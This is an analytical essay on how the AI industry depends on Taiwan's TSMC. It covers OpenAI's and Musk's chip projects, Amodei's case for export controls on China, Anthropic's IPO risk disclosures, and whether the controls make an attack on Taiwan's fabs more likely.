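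Broadcom had begun shipping Jalapeño to OpenAI by September. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the companies planned to install enough of the chips in 2027 to draw 1.3 gigawatts of power, and he expected more than five gigawatts in 2028 (Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*). Jalapeño gives OpenAI an alternative to Nvidia, but it comes from the same foundry as Nvidia's chips.

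Later versions of OpenAI's chip might be made outside Taiwan. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with Samsung on next-generation chips (Reuters, *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* interprets this as a possible second manufacturer beside TSMC. That would be OpenAI's first real step away from Taiwan, since Samsung has fabs in South Korea and Texas. However, OpenAI did not specify Samsung's role, and Ehsan notes that it could be limited to memory, which Samsung already supplies to Broadcom. An earlier report based on unnamed sources, TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly to Deploy Custom AI Chip on TSMC N3 by End-2026*, instead has OpenAI staying with TSMC. It describes a chip codenamed Titan, possibly the same one as Jalapeño, with a successor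 on TSMC's more advanced A16 process.

OpenAI has also asked Washington for help with domestic industry. In 2024 it hired two former Commerce Department officials who had worked on the CHIPS Act. Its September 2025 policy paper lists semiconductor fabs, data centres and power plants as AI infrastructure "now rising in the US and around the world" (OpenAI (2025)). In a letter to the White House, the company called for grants, loans and loan guarantees for industries in which Chinese investment distorts the market. According to Latitude Media, these include copper, aluminium, electrical steel, rare earths and semiconductor inputs. Public money for those inputs could make American fabs cheaper to supply, but it would not by itself bring leading-edge manufacturing to the United States.

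### Musk's Terafab

Musk announced Terafab in Austin, Texas, in March 2026, as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, which had acquired his AI company, xAI, the month before. The plan is to make chips for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots, and a separate high-power chip for use in space, where SpaceX wants to put data centres. Musk's argument was again about volume. Tesla's suppliers include TSMC, the memory maker Micron, and Samsung, which is due to make chips for it near Austin, but Fortune (2026) reports him saying that they could not meet all his needs. He expected Tesla and SpaceX to want more chips than the world produces, according to S&P Global.

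Some observers also see a geopolitical purpose. In November 2025, when Musk was still discussing fabs for Tesla alone, Zuhair's *Elon Musk's Plan to Build Chip Fabs Isn't About Competing With TSMC* presented them as a potential "safe haven" from uncertainty around Taiwan. The article relied on an analyst's view of the project, so it is weak evidence of Musk's own motives.

Whatever the motive, Terafab would reduce the exposure to Taiwan more than expanding TSMC there would. Contrary Research (2026) reports that in August 2026 SpaceX chose a site in Grimes County, Texas, for a complex that would make processors and memory and do advanced packaging. A chip could then go from blank wafer to finished unit without leaving Texas, whereas the AI chips TSMC makes in Arizona must still leave that state to be finished. Musk's companies would benefit most. Other buyers would gain only indirectly, if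 Tesla and SpaceX stopped competing with them for TSMC's wafers.

The money committed so far is a small part of what Musk's plan would cost. Terafab's goal is a million wafers a month, about 70% of TSMC's total capacity in 2024. Producing that many would take ten of TSMC's largest fabs, which would cost well over $200 billion at the prices Tom's Hardware gives. SpaceX is starting with $16.8 billion, less than the cost of one of those fabs.

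Wei was as sceptical of Musk as he had been of Altman. When a shareholder asked about Terafab at TSMC's annual meeting on 4 June 2026, he answered, "I would say only 'good luck'", and predicted that it would take a long time (KrASIA). His doubt deserves weight because it is about how quickly newcomers can learn to make leading-edge chips, which TSMC knows better than anyone, although he has an interest in discouraging a rival and has misjudged demand for AI chips before. TSMC needs two to three years to build a fab. Even at that speed, Terafab would not produce chips before the second half of 2028, and until then Musk's companies will have to buy from the suppliers he says are too small.

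## Dario Amodei and Anthropic: deny China chips, and disclose the dependence on Taiwan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written far more about who should be allowed to buy AI chips than about where they are made. He wants the United States and its allies to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China during the few years when he expects AI to become decisive. The American lead he wants to protect depends on factories in Taiwan, within range of Chinese missiles. Anthropic told investors about that dependence in October 2026, but Amodei says little about it in his policy essays.

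### Why he wants to deny China chips

Amodei's argument begins with how soon AI could become very powerful. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer.

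In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei illustrated how AI improves with spending on computing power. A model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He guessed that better methods also make any given result about four times cheaper each year, so a $100 million budget buys what would have cost $400 million a year earlier. Companies use the savings to train smarter models instead of buying fewer chips.

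He was answering people who thought that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made export controls pointless. DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to American ones on some tasks, and put its training cost at about $6 million. Amodei replied that he would have expected roughly this fall in cost anyway. He also pointed to reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion.

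He then argued that China could not make enough chips of its own. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In a Wall Street Journal article with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, he called Huawei's best AI chips "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's leading one and doubted that China could make enough of them. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured by total computing power. Chinese chipmakers lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

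Amodei saw two possible outcomes from these premises. If China gets millions of chips, it and the United States will both have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its AI to military use and drawing on its large industrial base. If China does not get them, the United States and its allies will lead alone, at least for a while, and might keep that lead because AI can help build better AI. He concluded that well-enforced export controls would largely determine which outcome occurs.

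A year later he added that slowing autocracies down by a few years would help with safety, because democracies could use the buffer to develop AI more carefully. In its paper, Anthropic aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months. In a 2025 interview with Amodei, ChinaTalk raised the tension between withholding chips and believing that AI will help people everywhere. In the DeepSeek essay he wrote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not AI's benefits in science and medicine.

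Amodei's position draws on his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop powerful AI before autocracies could. A critic in *Current Affairs* called this a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations" that sets good democracies against bad autocracies. Amodei has since written that democratic governments could also abuse AI, and that they need limits on how they use it at home.

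So far, controls have limited China's supply of chips more than the quality of its models. They began in 2022, but in May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead". It blamed smuggling, Chinese companies' use of rented computing power in South-East Asia, which US controls did not then cover, and distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. In one smuggling case, US prosecutors accused three people of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Amodei argued in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

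Anthropic's best evidence that chips matter is that Chinese AI executives themselves name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. The small gap could still suggest that chips matter less than Amodei thinks. If Chinese companies can stay close by copying American models, blocking chips alone will not produce the lead he wants.

### Huang's case for selling to China

Jensen Huang takes the opposite view. He has argued that developers everywhere, including in China, should build on American chips, and that shutting Nvidia out gives the Chinese market to Huawei. On this view, export controls reduce American companies' sales and help a competitor grow faster.

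The dispute intensified in January 2026, when Washington was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. *Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Amodei gave three interviews at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He told Bloomberg that shipping the chips would be "a big mistake" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He extended the comparison in his essay that month, likening the claim that America wins by spreading its technology around the world to boasting that Boeing made the casings of North Korea's missiles.

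The comparison shows how strongly Amodei feels but does not address Huang's point about Huawei. Anthropic responds to that point by noting that Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls, so selling China Nvidia chips would probably not end the effort. The company also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud provider who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, sales would add to China's computing power without holding Huawei back.

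Each man's position serves his company's commercial interests. Nvidia would gain a large market in China. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and when chips are scarce, any that Nvidia cannot sell to China may go to Anthropic's suppliers.

### Taiwan in his essays and interviews

On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Amodei listed losing Taiwan's fabs, along with running out of data, among the things that might derail rapid AI progress. He mentioned it in passing and did not develop it into a policy argument.

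The table shows how he and Anthropic treat Taiwan when they do argue about policy.

| Date | Text | Main proposal on chips | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | Enforce and tighten controls | No mention |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres | A democracy to defend |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's *2028* | Close loopholes in the controls | One mention, as a home of chip innovation |
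| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Share chips among democracies and deny them to adversaries | No mention |

In the DeepSeek essay he referred to "US-made chips". American companies design these chips, but in January 2025 TSMC made nearly all of them in Taiwan. His argument treats the supply as something Washington controls. Washington can decide who may buy the chips, but it cannot guarantee that TSMC will be able to make them.

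Unlike Huang, Amodei writes about Taiwan needing to defend itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he expected drones to be important in defending the island, as they have been in Ukraine. He also described Taiwan as under cyber attack and named it among the democracies that most urgently need help from AI. In these passages he discusses Taiwan as a threatened democracy, not as the source of Anthropic's computing power.

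The omission is most striking in Amodei's latest plan. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a coalition of democracies whose members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment, keep both from adversaries, and defend each other with AI. Without Taiwan, the coalition would have few advanced chips to share. Yet Amodei describes it as an arrangement among "sovereign states", and most governments, including the US government, do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state. He does not explain whether Taiwan could join, or whether mutual defence would oblige members to fight for it.

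### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and planned to list on Nasdaq under the symbol "ANT" (Anthropic (2026)). Some investors expected a valuation of up to $2 trillion. According to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the company priced its shares on 18 November.

The next day, 翁 (2026) led a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險*, with Anthropic's warning that the concentration of the world's chip capacity in Taiwan could pose a major risk to the AI industry. In *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, Chen (2026) wrote in the trade publication DIGITIMES that Anthropic relies for much of its computing power on a few, mainly East Asian, makers of chips and memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from South Korea,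 so a war in the region could interrupt supplies of both processors and memory.

Companies must by law disclose risk factors, and they list dangers they consider remote as well as ones they expect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Amodei as chief executive on its cover, but the warning is the company's. It shows that Anthropic considers the concentration serious enough to tell shareholders about. It doesn't indicate how likely Amodei thinks a war is.

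Anthropic also disclosed risks from the rivalry between the United States and China, which *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises. Washington could impose export controls or restrict AI companies' dealings with Chinese customers, and Beijing could retaliate by limiting access to American models. Export controls, Amodei's preferred policy, are thus also a business risk for his company. According to FutureSearch, the US Commerce Department had placed an export-control order on Anthropic's Claude Fable model, which it lifted on 30 June 2026.

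### Three kinds of chip from one foundry

Using Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips protects Anthropic if one designer raises prices, delivers late or has a faulty product. It does little against a stoppage in Taiwan, because TSMC makes all three.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy this computing power at roughly $800 billion, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue, so Anthropic is counting on very fast growth. Revenue rose 45% in that quarter. If it kept rising at that pace, it would double in under six months, and the company would soon need chips that TSMC has not yet made.

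If Taiwan stopped shipping, Anthropic could keep using the chips already in its suppliers' data centres, but it would struggle to add more. Its $131 billion of cash would help it bid for the remaining capacity, although its main suppliers need chips too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a Google deal reported at up to a million chips, an Amazon deal reported at nearly $100 billion, and an agreement with Musk's SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Google and SpaceX have their own AI models, and either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement. In a severe shortage, Anthropic could lose some of the capacity it now rents. Having several suppliers would help, since they might not all cut it off.

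A chip made outside Taiwan would do more to reduce the risk. The Information has reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom AI chip. Production in Samsung's own fabs would give Anthropic processors that did not depend on TSMC, but with the companies reported only to be in talks, finished chips would still be a long way off.

### Do export controls make an attack more likely?

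The most serious objection to Amodei's policy is that it could endanger the fabs his own company relies on. Ben Thompson made this case in Stratechery in January 2026, in reply to the Davos remarks. He wrote that the United States once briefly had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but that AI is different because it depends on factories in Taiwan, which China could destroy with missiles without invading. If America alone had AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military advantage, he argued, China's best move would be to take TSMC "off of the board".

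Thompson would therefore make China more dependent on Taiwan. He favours selling China Nvidia chips and letting Huawei and other Chinese companies order from TSMC directly. Like Amodei, he would ban the sale of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. His aim is to keep them from replacing TSMC.

Part of the objection is that a China that cannot buy Taiwan's best AI chips would lose less if the fabs were destroyed. But the controls cover only the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and Chinese factories also need Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and other machines. McKinsey estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would hurt China's economy more than America's. The estimate dates from 2022, the year the controls began, but it suggests that they have removed only part of what China would lose in a war.

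China's possible gain from attacking Taiwan is a harder problem for Amodei, because it follows from his own premises. He believes that a temporary lead in AI could become a lasting one. A Chinese leader who believed the same might decide that waiting was more dangerous than attacking. The more decisive AI is, the stronger Amodei's case for chip controls becomes, but China's motive to destroy the source of America's chips also grows.

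Anthropic's *2028* paper contains a partial reply to Thompson. In its favourable scenario, America's "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression". That could be true once the United States has the advantage, but Thompson is worried about the years before, when China can see the lead growing and can still interrupt it. Anthropic does not discuss that period or an attack on Taiwan.

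A better reply is that America would keep the chips it already has if TSMC were destroyed. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A strike would stop that lead from growing quickly but would not erase it. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would need 25 years to match the computing power of Nvidia's chips for that year. Huawei's output would presumably grow, and American chips would age, but China would still spend years catching up, after a war that had wrecked its economy. A strike would make most sense before American companies had enough chips to build decisive AI. If Amodei was right that they would reach that point in 2026 or 2027, the period of danger may soon be over, but it will last longer if powerful AI takes longer to build.

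Thompson's remedy also has drawbacks. Chips that China has already bought would keep working during a war, so large sales now could leave it better prepared for one. Only its need for future chips would restrain it. That restraint would be stronger if Huawei designed its products for TSMC's processes, as Thompson wants, but China's armed forces would benefit in the meantime. Anthropic notes that these forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. If Beijing would attack Taiwan regardless of the economic loss, the sales would not reduce the risk of war.

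Neither Thompson nor Anthropic offers evidence of how Chinese leaders weigh TSMC's role in American AI. Both reason from incentives, and on that basis controls probably give China somewhat more reason to strike the fabs, though a war would still be enormously damaging. Fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan would reduce what China could gain from a strike, and they would not give China any chips. Anthropic's favourable scenario assumes that more American and allied chipmaking capacity will open by 2028, but its recommendations cover enforcing controls, protecting American models from copying, and exporting American AI, not building that capacity.
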